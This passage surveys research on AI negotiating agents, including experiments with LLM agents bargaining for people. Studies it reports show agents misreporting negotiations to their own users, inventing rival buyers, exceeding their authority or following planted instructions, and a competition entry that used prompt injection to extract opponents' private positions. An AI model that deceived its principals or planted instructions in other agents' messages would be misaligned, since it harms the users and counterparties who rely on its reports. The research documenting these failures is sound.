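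*Power to bind.* A bid commits the supplier, and an acceptance commits the customer. Either can still withdraw by paying a penalty that grows with time, which encourages an agent that cannot deliver to admit it early. In the example, the firm printing the boxes backs out partway through and pays its penalty, and the customer's agent calls for new bids. The session also records what everyone has promised, so an agent cannot escape a bad contract by switching off its computer. The market can check credit and collect penalties, but it cannot do a supplier's work, and Collins and colleagues concede that it can ensure performance only within the limits of its enforcement powers.

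The design was a proposal, with building and testing left for later. It also does not settle who would pay for the market.

### Who pays the mediator

A mediator that profits from trades has a reason to prevent some sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the most profitable rule for a broker that controls all trade between the two sides. In the 0-to-1 example, the broker allows a sale only when the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/2, while the best rule for the traders requires a gap of only 1/4. When a sale occurs, the broker pays the seller v − 1/2 and charges the buyer c + 1/2.

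If the workshop's cost were 30, for example, the broker would pay the workshop 50, charge the buyer 80 and keep the difference of 30. At the true cost of 60, the broker would refuse to arrange the sale. On average, half of the possible gains are lost, the broker takes a quarter, and the two traders share the remaining quarter.

A free mediator avoids this conflict. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3 barter goods for 200 rounds. An agent could take its partner's goods without handing over its own, and the researchers gradually added 16 agents that always did so. A free mediator guaranteed the exchange if both sides delegated it, and the agents used this mediator for 57.8% of their trades.

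Of the eight arrangements that Ng and Shen compared, the free mediator gave honest agents the highest total utility, 1,556, compared with 1,352 for the runner-up and 1,209 when agents could only talk. They ran each arrangement only once, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. In another run with the same mediator, cheats had instructions to sabotage the market, yet the honest agents ended up with 1,773. That increase of 217 is larger than the mediator's lead of 204 over the runner-up.

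Someone has to cover the costs of a free mediator, and the traders could do so themselves by paying a fee before they learn their figures. In the parts example, suppose again that each firm's figure may be anywhere from 0 to 100. If each firm pays about 8.30 for every negotiation, whether or not it leads to a sale, the two fees cover the average subsidy of about 16.70 needed to make every worthwhile sale possible. Each firm would still gain about 8.30 on average after paying the fee.

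This is consistent with the theorem because it drops the requirement that each side want to take part whatever its figure. A buyer that learns the next batch is worth less than about 41 to it would expect to lose money in that negotiation and would rather skip it. The arrangement therefore works only if the mediator can hold the firms to a commitment they made before they knew their figures.

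## Giving an agent a person's preferences and authority

Rules that reward honest reports are useful only if the agent has accurate information to report. The workshop can look up what a batch of parts costs it, but a person looking for a flat has no record of what an early moving date is worth to them and may never have thought about it.

In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Tim Baarslag and colleagues asked why people so rarely let software negotiate for them. They named three things such agents would need. First, an agent must represent the user accurately, which means learning what the user wants without wearing them out. Second, it needs a long-term perspective, because a deal with a landlord or an employer affects later dealings with the same person. Third, it needs the user's trust, because nobody will hand over the decision without it.

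### Inferring a thousand scores from a few answers

Suppose a tenant's agent has to settle five issues with a landlord: rent, moving date, length of lease, furniture and parking. If each issue has four options, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals. The tenant would need almost three hours to rate them all at ten seconds each. If the agent assumed nothing about her tastes and asked her to compare deals two at a time, she might have to answer about 8,770 questions to produce a complete ranking.

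Additive scoring, which Faratin and colleagues used for their agents, greatly reduces the information an agent needs. If the best option on each issue scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the agent needs only the two middle scores for each issue and the weights of the five issues. The weights add up to 1, so four of them determine the fifth. The agent can therefore calculate all 1,024 utilities from 14 numbers: ten scores and four weights.

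An agent can infer how much weight a tenant puts on rent and moving date by asking her to choose between flats. Most people can make such choices, though few can state the weights themselves. Suppose the possible rents are 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200, the possible dates are the first of May, June, July and August, and scores fall in equal steps as the rent rises or the date gets later. The agent first asks whether the tenant would rather pay 1,000 from June or 1,100 from May. She picks the cheaper flat, so rent has the larger weight. The agent then asks whether she would rather pay 1,000 from July or 1,100 from May. She picks May, so two steps in date matter more to her than one step in rent, and the weight on rent is less than twice the weight on date. If these were the only issues and the weights added up to 1, the weight on rent would be between 0.50 and 0.67.

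The inference is reliable only if the tenant's preferences have the assumed form. Suppose her present lease ends on 31 May. A July start is then far worse for her than a June one, because she needs a home by June. The agent would misread her second answer as a general preference for early dates. Having her rate a few whole packages, as INSPIRE's users did, could expose such a mistake.

The agent also has to know when to stop asking. Suppose it can get deal A, which is worth 30 to the tenant, or deal B, which the agent thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or 40 to her. Without asking, it should take A, because B is worth only 25 on average. If it asks, it takes B when the answer is 40 and A otherwise, for an average of 35. Asking raises the average by 5, so the agent should ask if the interruption would bother her less than a loss of 5. If B were worth either 10 or 28, asking would gain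 nothing, because the agent would take A whatever she answered.

The value of the question also depends on how the landlord is likely to respond. If he would refuse B four times in five but leave A open, the question is worth only 1, and the agent may do better to wait until B looks achievable. This is a reason to spread questions over the talks instead of asking them all beforehand. An agent that looks only one question ahead can still stop asking too early, since two answers together may change a decision that neither would change alone. The agent also has to guess how much the tenant minds being interrupted, which is another preference she has not stated.

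### A five-minute chat and a book swap

With a language model, the tenant could skip the paired choices and just talk. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns that way. It followed Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which each agent's instructions came from an interview with the person it represented. In *Project Swap*, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Each then sent an agent built on Claude to an open trading floor to negotiate deals with the other agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

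According to Anthropic, each agent used the chat to learn about the person it represented. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score how well the agents represented them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), reports instead that the agents received a ranked list before they traded, but Anthropic's account is more reliable.

After the five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so the agent put about 27 of them in the right order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. An agent this accurate, choosing between two of the books, would pick the wrong one about four times in ten. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is. Some of the disagreement may not be due to the agent, since a person who ranks unread books could easily order them differently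 a week later.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Suppose a reader praises a biography of Darwin, and her agent concludes that she likes biographies when she actually likes science. The agent may bargain expertly and get her the best biography in the market, even though it is only her eighth choice of book. The agent might have avoided this by asking her another question, but not by bargaining better.

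Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Agents told to be tough did only slightly better, according to 凤凰网. This is a problem for users, because the instructions are the part they write themselves. Telling an agent to bargain hard also doesn't tell it what its user likes. However, the stakes were low because colleagues were swapping books they wanted to get rid of, so the results may not carry over to negotiating a lease or a salary.

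### Adviser, coach or delegate

A person can keep the final decision in case her agent has misunderstood her. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested what people gain or lose by doing so. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, and each colour had a different, private value to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. Players earned a bonus that rose with their gains.

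Everyone played three games, with a different kind of help in each, and could ignore the help on any turn:

- The *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could change before submitting it.
- The *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column of the table gives the change in a group's total gain compared with groups that had no AI, in percentage points of the highest possible total:

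| Mode | Players who would choose it for future games | Players who used it for at least one proposal | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 72% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | 62% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | 65% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. The most popular mode brought players almost no gain, and fewer than one in five chose the mode with the largest gain.

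The gain from delegating is less certain than the abstract of *Choose Your Agent* suggests. Its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold, after a correction for testing three modes at once. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment with the same rules. They reached about 54% of the possible total, so the estimated gain would put the delegate groups at about 62%. That estimate looks a little high, because groups made up entirely of agents reached 59.5% in simulation.

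Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call a human filter. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began as AI proposals produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players devised alone. But players often altered or ignored the advice and went back to cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one. Time pressure may have contributed, since players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the model took more than ten of them to respond, which left users less time to consider its advice.

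Zhu and colleagues' game also avoided the book traders' problem, because it assigned each player the value of every chip and so left no preferences to misunderstand. Users have much better reason to insist on a veto when their agent ranks 61% of pairs correctly.

### Agents with their users present

A user can also let the agent negotiate but stay available for questions. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with having the agent negotiate alone, in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models. An agent without a user received the preferences in its prompt. An agent with a user had to ask for them, could consult the user during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to the final deal. The model GPT-5.6 Terra played the users.

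Parties with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They earned 36% more in a sale where only the price was negotiable and 26% more in a game of dividing $100. Their earnings did not change significantly in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods and could gain by finding good trades. The users seem to have made the agents firmer without making them better at finding joint gains. Agents with users made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, and conceded less each time.

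An opening conversation alone produced about half of the gain. A user who answered only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain. A capable model played the user, so some of the benefit may have come from adding a second negotiator to the team, and real people might help less. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19% from having a user, while GPT-5.6 Terra, whose user was the same model as itself, gained 9.6%.

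The agents became less honest. The share of runs in which an agent presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand rose from 3% to 17%. In one such run, the user had described a target as strong but not a hard minimum, and the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. The share of runs with conduct that Pan and colleagues class as misaligned towards the other party, such as false statements about the talks or threats to turn to nonexistent buyers, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%.

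In 14.3% of runs the agent misled or pressured its own user, mostly by misreporting the negotiation. One agent urged its user to accept a price, saying the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It has no equivalent in the condition where agents worked alone, because those agents had no user to mislead. The finding weakens the case for consent as a safeguard, because users could not see the talks and based their decisions on what their agents told them. None of this behaviour was associated with higher payouts, so anyone who looked only at the deals would miss it.

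### What the law asks of an agent

People have long had to rely on human agents who know more about the talks than they do, and the law of agency deals with this problem. It includes rules on when an agent's promise binds the principal. *Actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent it may do. *Apparent authority* covers what the other side can reasonably infer from the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose a gallery owner tells her assistant not to sell a painting for less than 5,000, and he sells it for 4,500 to a customer who doesn't know about the limit. The sale probably binds the owner, because she put the assistant behind the counter. The assistant has breached his duty to her and may have to compensate her for the loss.

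Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, for five duties that an agent owes its principal. Loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit. A human agent may not take a secret commission from the other side, or act for both sides without their consent. Obedience requires the agent to stay within its actual authority, and confidentiality requires it to protect what the principal has told it. Candour requires it to give the principal the facts needed for a decision, such as the true terms of an offer. Diligence requires it to pursue the principal's case with reasonable effort.

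None of these duties falls on a program. The *Restatement* treats software as a tool of the person who uses it, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. Two programs can still form a contract, even if no human has reviewed what they did, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted. Companies are also responsible for what their software tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

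The law has some rules for how AI models form contracts for people, but almost none for their loyalty to those people. Anthropic made a broader claim after Project Deal, writing that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people do not yet exist, as quoted in Futurism's *Art of the Deal*. If a person's software agrees to pay 700 against her instructions, the contract may well bind her, and she cannot sue the software for disloyalty. She would have to sue the company that supplied it, under the company's terms of service or consumer law, and courts have barely begun to deal with such cases. Liu cites several legal scholars who argue that developers should design AI agents as fiduciaries, meaning agents with a legal duty of loyalty.

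凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the other side saw this document, it could hardly claim that it thought the agent had wider powers. But if the document states the user's highest price, the other side also learns her reservation value. A safer version would list the issues that the agent may settle and require her approval for any price.

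### Testing an agent against its mandate

Liu turned the five duties into a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench, with 1,764 scenarios such as refund claims, hospital bills and private sales. Suppose a tenant wants her deposit of 1,000 back. She tells her agent to accept any offer of at least 800, to ask her about offers between 600 and 800, and to refuse anything lower. The agent exceeds its authority if it accepts 750 without asking, and breaches its duty of loyalty if it accepts 550.

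In 28% of the basic situations, the agent needs permission before it sends certain documents. In 30%, the principal tightens the limit at the third turn. If the tenant raised her minimum to 700, an agent that then settled for 650 would be following an outdated instruction. In 10% of scenarios no acceptable deal exists, and the agent should walk away.

A fixed program makes the other side's offers. If the agent reveals its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and stays there. Liu tested a careful rule-based agent that obtained on average 70% of the available gain above its limit. With a limit of 600 and a landlord who could go up to 900, that would be a settlement of 810. When Liu added a single sentence stating the limit, the gain fell to zero. This follows from how Liu programmed the opponent. Today's language models are less harsh and often fail to exploit a limit they have learned,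 so the result is best read as the loss from revealing a limit to an opponent that fully exploits it.

Liu then tested 17 open-weight language models. A model succeeded if it reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The careful rule-based agent did so in 92% of scenarios, though Liu knew how the scenarios were built when writing it. The language models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. Depending on the model, they revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios, and agreed to a deal or sent a document without the necessary approval in 2% to 23%. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, they followed it 5% to 57% of the time.

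Across all the models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty. A user who knew only that her agent had reached a deal could not tell whether it breached one. Liu tried remedies on one model, and neither better prompts nor a guard written in code raised its success rate substantially. Liu ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low and included no leading proprietary model, so the figures probably understate what the best agents of late 2026 could do.

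### How hard an agent should press

An agent that fulfils every duty in Liu's test may still leave the other party much worse off than necessary. Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client and still reach fair outcomes, according to summaries of a *Financial Times* report by 凤凰网 and by Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents.

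An agent has good reason to press hard for the person it represents. If it concedes out of fairness, it gives away someone else's money, often on a guess about which side needs it more. The other side usually has someone arguing for it, and when only one side holds back, that side can end up worse off, as the accommodating agents did in Klein and colleagues' simulation. A person who suspects that her agent will meet an employer halfway on principle will not let it negotiate her salary.

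However, pressing harder over a price only moves money from one person to another, and if the model matters more than the instructions, as in Project Swap, the money tends to go to whoever has the better model. Many negotiations also take place among people who will meet again. For example, Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add dishes to one group order. An agent that always gets its user's choice of lunch may lose its user some goodwill in the office, and avoiding that takes the long-term perspective that Baarslag and colleagues found missing.

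Lawyers have a partial answer, though it concerns honesty more than generosity. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but ordinarily don't treat what a client would accept as a material fact. A lawyer can usually say her client's lowest price is 80 when it is really 60, but she generally can't invent a rival buyer. AI companies might want a stricter standard, because a model that bluffs in one negotiation is likely to bluff in thousands of others, and the agents it meets will learn to discount what it says even when it is telling the truth.

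Concessions are harder to judge. 凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted books their users ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. Many of the employees would probably have approved, since the aim was for everyone to get a book. A tenant might not approve if their agent were equally considerate towards a large property company. Some users do care about the other side's interests, as Mohammad's procurement manager did, and an agent can ask about this as it asks about rent or moving dates. If it hasn't asked, it has little basis for accepting a worse deal for its user to benefit the other side.

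## How well language-model agents bargain for people

Faratin and colleagues built their agents from separate parts. A utility function scored each contract, a tactic chose the next offer, and a fixed rule determined whether to accept. In a language-model agent, one model does all of this by writing text. Given its instructions and the conversation so far, it writes a message that may contain an offer, reasons for it, an acceptance, or all three. Nobody has to list the issues in advance. The agent often has only a description of what its user wants, not an explicit utility function.

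A language-model agent can negotiate over things its designers did not foresee. In one of Anthropic's experiments, two agents arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. But this flexibility comes without a built-in price limit. Faratin and colleagues' formula caps offers at the buyer's highest price, while a language model has no such cap unless a developer adds one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent got a discount and closed the deal at $900.

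The best of these agents bargain well by human standards. *PieArena* (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and been coached for the task just beforehand. As more people delegate bargaining, however, an agent's opponent will often be another agent, and most recent experiments study that case.

### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees to buy and sell belongings through agents, and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into each agent's instructions and gave each person $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's Slack without consulting their users.

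Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees learned which it was only after answering a survey. In that market, agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

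The stronger model got better terms on both sides of a sale:

| Comparison | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person, mixed markets | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item, sold by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher |
| Price when Opus sells, all four markets | $2.68 higher |
| Price when Opus buys, all four markets | $2.45 lower |

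The last two differences are 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Some individual gaps were much larger. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. For a lab-grown ruby, Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35, while Opus asked $60 and several interested buyers bid it up to $65.

These price estimates come only from completed deals. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the gap reflects that skill rather than haggling. The gap also depends on the setting, since Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations.

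People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both parties, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic draws the uncomfortable implication that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out.

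That may well be true, but 28 people are too few to settle it. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of them had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Owners also had little reason to notice a loss of a couple of dollars on something they wanted to get rid of. In a salary negotiation the loss could be large, but the user would see only one outcome and have nothing to compare it with.

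The participants in Project Deal were all volunteers from one company, trading with each other in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. The agents also made mistakes that consulting their users would have caught. One bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and another invented a story about moving into a new home. Still, 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this.

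### Warm and aggressive instructions

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to bargain hard and open with low offers. The hard bargainers gained no statistically significant advantage. Their agents sold items for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for almost all the difference. As buyers, they didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its user's request.

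Project Swap, Anthropic's sequel, again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But a user's words can still make a difference. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, and compared the results with negotiations between people. Outcomes varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people did. Who had written an agent's instructions mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this finding and its own. The two are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic only compared aggressive instructions with all others. People's instructions can differ in many other ways, such as how they describe a fair price or when they tell the agent to walk away.

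The largest test of instructions for negotiating agents was a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Entrants from over 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. The scenarios ranged from simple sales to contracts with several issues.

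According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warm agents had better outcomes, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end in deadlock. In a hypothetical case, an aggressive agent that gains 30 from each deal but closes only half of its negotiations averages 15 per negotiation, while a warm agent that gains 20 and closes nine out of ten averages 18. The ranking would reverse if the aggressive agent closed two-thirds of its negotiations, so the finding depends on how readily the other agents walk away.

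PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that opponents routinely walked away from one entry that was told only winning mattered. Another, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport first and then use what it learned to claim value. It did well both on deals and on its counterparts' satisfaction, but its warmth was a tactic and did not make it more generous. Entrants chose their own prompts, so warm agents may have done well because the people who wrote them were better at writing prompts in general.

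Two other successful entries relied on methods that people cannot easily copy. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for every negotiation by reasoning in writing. "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that tricked opponents into revealing their private positions. Its success may not last, because the method would stop working against agents built to resist planted instructions. The results first appeared in March 2025, so the models behind them are more than a year and a half old. Newer agents might be harder to trick and less inclined to walk away from an aggressive opponent.

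### Value created, transferred and lost

Project Deal compared agents with one another, but not with the best any agent could have done. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used game theory as the benchmark. In their simulated supply chain, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, so it could pretend that demand is weak to try to get a lower price.

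The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a version of Rubinstein's perfect equilibrium in which each side also updates its beliefs about the other rationally after every offer. Bargainers who played this way would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, which they sorted into three tiers. The table gives the joint profit as a share of the highest possible, before counting any cost of delay:

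| Tier | Models | Joint profit | Rounds | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Capable agents created more value, apparently because they kept searching instead of settling for an early offer. However, results varied widely within the baseline tier. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 98.7%, while Qwen2.5-14B reached 89.8% and GPT-4o mini 84.6%. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o mini are the only models of the nine without a reasoning mode, so the ability to reason before answering may matter more than the tier.

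An agent that doesn't calculate carefully can agree to a contract on which it should expect a loss. Suppose a buyer resells units at 60 each and demand averages 40 units. If it agrees to take 40 at 55 each, it pays 2,200. Because demand varies, it can expect to sell only about 36 of them, for about 2,160. An agent that looks only at the margin of 5 a unit would miss this loss. A few lines of ordinary code could check every contract for this before the agent signs, and Liang and Xu consider such a check necessary for weaker models.

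The agents also lost value by taking too long. When Liang and Xu discounted profits for delay, as Rubinstein's model does, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible joint profit, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. The flagship models lost their advantage because their extra rounds cancelled the gains from their better contracts. A round between two programs takes seconds, so this loss would be far smaller in most real purchases, though it would matter if a manager had to approve each counter-offer. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

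The agents' split of the profit depended a good deal on which company had made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A model can be very good at finding an efficient contract and still leave most of the profit to the other side. Qwen3-Max created 98.7% of the possible profit with its own copies, but kept only 27% of the profit as a seller against flagship models from other companies. In these matches between companies, Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

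In Anthropic's Project Deal, the strong and weak models came from the same company, and the stronger model bargained better. Liang and Xu found the same pattern among OpenAI's models. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the profit and a GPT-5 mini buyer got 35.2%. But when the models came from different companies, the more capable one did not reliably get the larger share, so the lesson of Project Deal does not always hold across companies.

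The patience assigned to each agent in its prompt, expressed as a discount factor, affected the division most. A user can set this number regardless of how much delay would hurt them. But each agent in the experiment received both discount factors as facts. A real counterpart would have to decide whether to believe a claim of great patience, so the setting would probably matter less outside the laboratory. The experiment included no Claude models, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models that appear in the next study.

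### How full disclosure can reduce trade

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Should Know What?* that two agents often find it hard to strike a deal even when they know everything about each other. They tested ten models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5; Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash; and xAI's Grok 4.3 and 4.7. In the main experiments, copies of the same model traded with each other, each instructed to maximise its own gain.

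The clearest results come from an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent names one price and cannot revise it. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and the auction stops at the first pair that fails. Under *coarse* disclosure, agents learned only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under *full* disclosure, they learned every exact figure. The table shows the gains that agents achieved, as a share of the maximum:

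| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Suppose the workshop and the buyer from the parts example meet in such an auction. If neither knows the other's figure, the workshop might ask 70 and the buyer might bid 90, so they trade at 80. If both know that the cost is 60 and the value is 100, the workshop might ask 90 and the buyer might bid 70, so they lose a sale worth 40 to them in total. In the experiment, full disclosure led seller agents on every model to ask further above their costs, and buyer agents on all but one model to bid further below their values.

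Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem attributes lost sales to private information, but these agents lost sales even after all private information had been disclosed. They struggled to agree because many prices would have suited both sides, each agent aimed for the end of the range that favoured it, and they had only one attempt. This would also explain why full disclosure did the most harm where the gains from trade were large. In those markets, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades under full disclosure.

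Disclosure had more varied effects when agents could talk, in a game where two agents swapped two kinds of goods and could exchange eight messages. Full disclosure lowered the total gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, but raised those of GPT-6 Luna agents from 68.9% to 79.0% and those of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1% to 85.6%.

Agents can reach a worse joint outcome when they know each other's exact values. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew only each other's rankings swapped two units of each good, which was the best possible trade. When they knew the exact values, one agent gave one unit and received two. It gained more than before, but the pair achieved only 75% of the possible total gain. GPT-6 Sol agents made such counter-offers more than twice as often under full disclosure, in markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make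 them. In those markets, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

With ten goods instead of two, full disclosure improved the results of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. The main difficulty was now finding a good trade among so many possible ones, and exact values helped with that. Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator that proposed trades for both sides to accept or refuse. The results were close to the best possible, even in markets where direct negotiation went better under coarse disclosure. A user might therefore do well to give precise preferences to a neutral mediator but only rough ones to the other agent.

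When agents bargained over one price, exact information made some deals very lopsided. With six messages, Grok 4.7 agents agreed 80% of the time under coarse disclosure and every time under full disclosure, but under full disclosure a seller that spoke first took 98.7% of the surplus. Erdogan and colleagues measure balance, so such deals score badly. By the standards of game theory, the seller played well, because the seller that speaks first also makes the last offer. The buyer can only accept or refuse that offer, so a rational buyer should accept even a tiny share of the surplus. Claude Opus 5.5 agents divided the surplus almost evenly in the same game, which is fairer but further from what game theory predicts.

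These are the newest models in any of the studies here, so better models do not seem to remove the problem. But in the experiments, every agent has exact figures for its user's preferences, which real agents rarely have. Erdogan and colleagues also chose markets to bring out particular effects, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how often they would occur in ordinary trade.

### Agreements that agents fail to keep

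In most of these games, a deal takes effect as soon as one agent accepts. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested what happens when the agents have to carry out the agreement themselves. Two agents draw on a shared stock of materials, such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need certain combinations of them. In each of four rounds, the agents send up to five messages each, then separately submit their purchases. If their combined orders for any material exceed the stock, both get nothing for that round.

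Suppose two agents are dividing ten units of stone. One proposes to take six and leave four, and the other agrees. But when the first agent places its order, it works out its best purchase from scratch and orders seven. The orders exceed the supply, and both agents lose their reward.

Yao and colleagues ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model could work out the best division alone when it had all the information, but together the agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. A language model labelled 41.7% of those failures as cases where an agent had abandoned an agreement. Its labels matched human ones only moderately well, so that share is approximate. Some of the broken promises may have been deliberate, since nothing bound the agents to keep them. But if an agreement uses up the supply, an agent that takes more than its share usually destroys its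 own reward as well.

In less dramatic failures, agents often accepted an early proposal before they knew enough to judge it, or split a material equally when their projects called for unequal amounts. They also repeated a poor division because it had not gone wrong the last time. Agents still did far better when they could talk. In the games with the most conflict, talking raised their joint reward from 18% of the maximum to 63%. Pairs of different models sometimes did better than two copies of the same model. In these high-conflict games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8%, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played with a copy of itself.

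Letting the agents see each other's projects reduced only some of these problems. When Yao and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, orders that exceeded the supply fell from 12.3% of rounds to 8.1%, and needless equal splits nearly vanished. But the agents abandoned agreements about as often as before, and they became twice as likely to repeat a poor division.

The older protocols avoid much of this trouble because an acceptance refers to a specific offer and a program records the terms. Developers can do the same for language-model agents by letting them talk freely but requiring offers and acceptances in a fixed format. Someone still has to check what the agents enter. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o mini had put the price per unit in the space for the total payment. Yao and colleagues did not test flagship models. Erdogan and colleagues tested newer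 models, but these could not break an agreement because acceptance carried out the trade automatically. Neither study shows whether the strongest models still lose track of their promises.

### Procurement agents in commercial use

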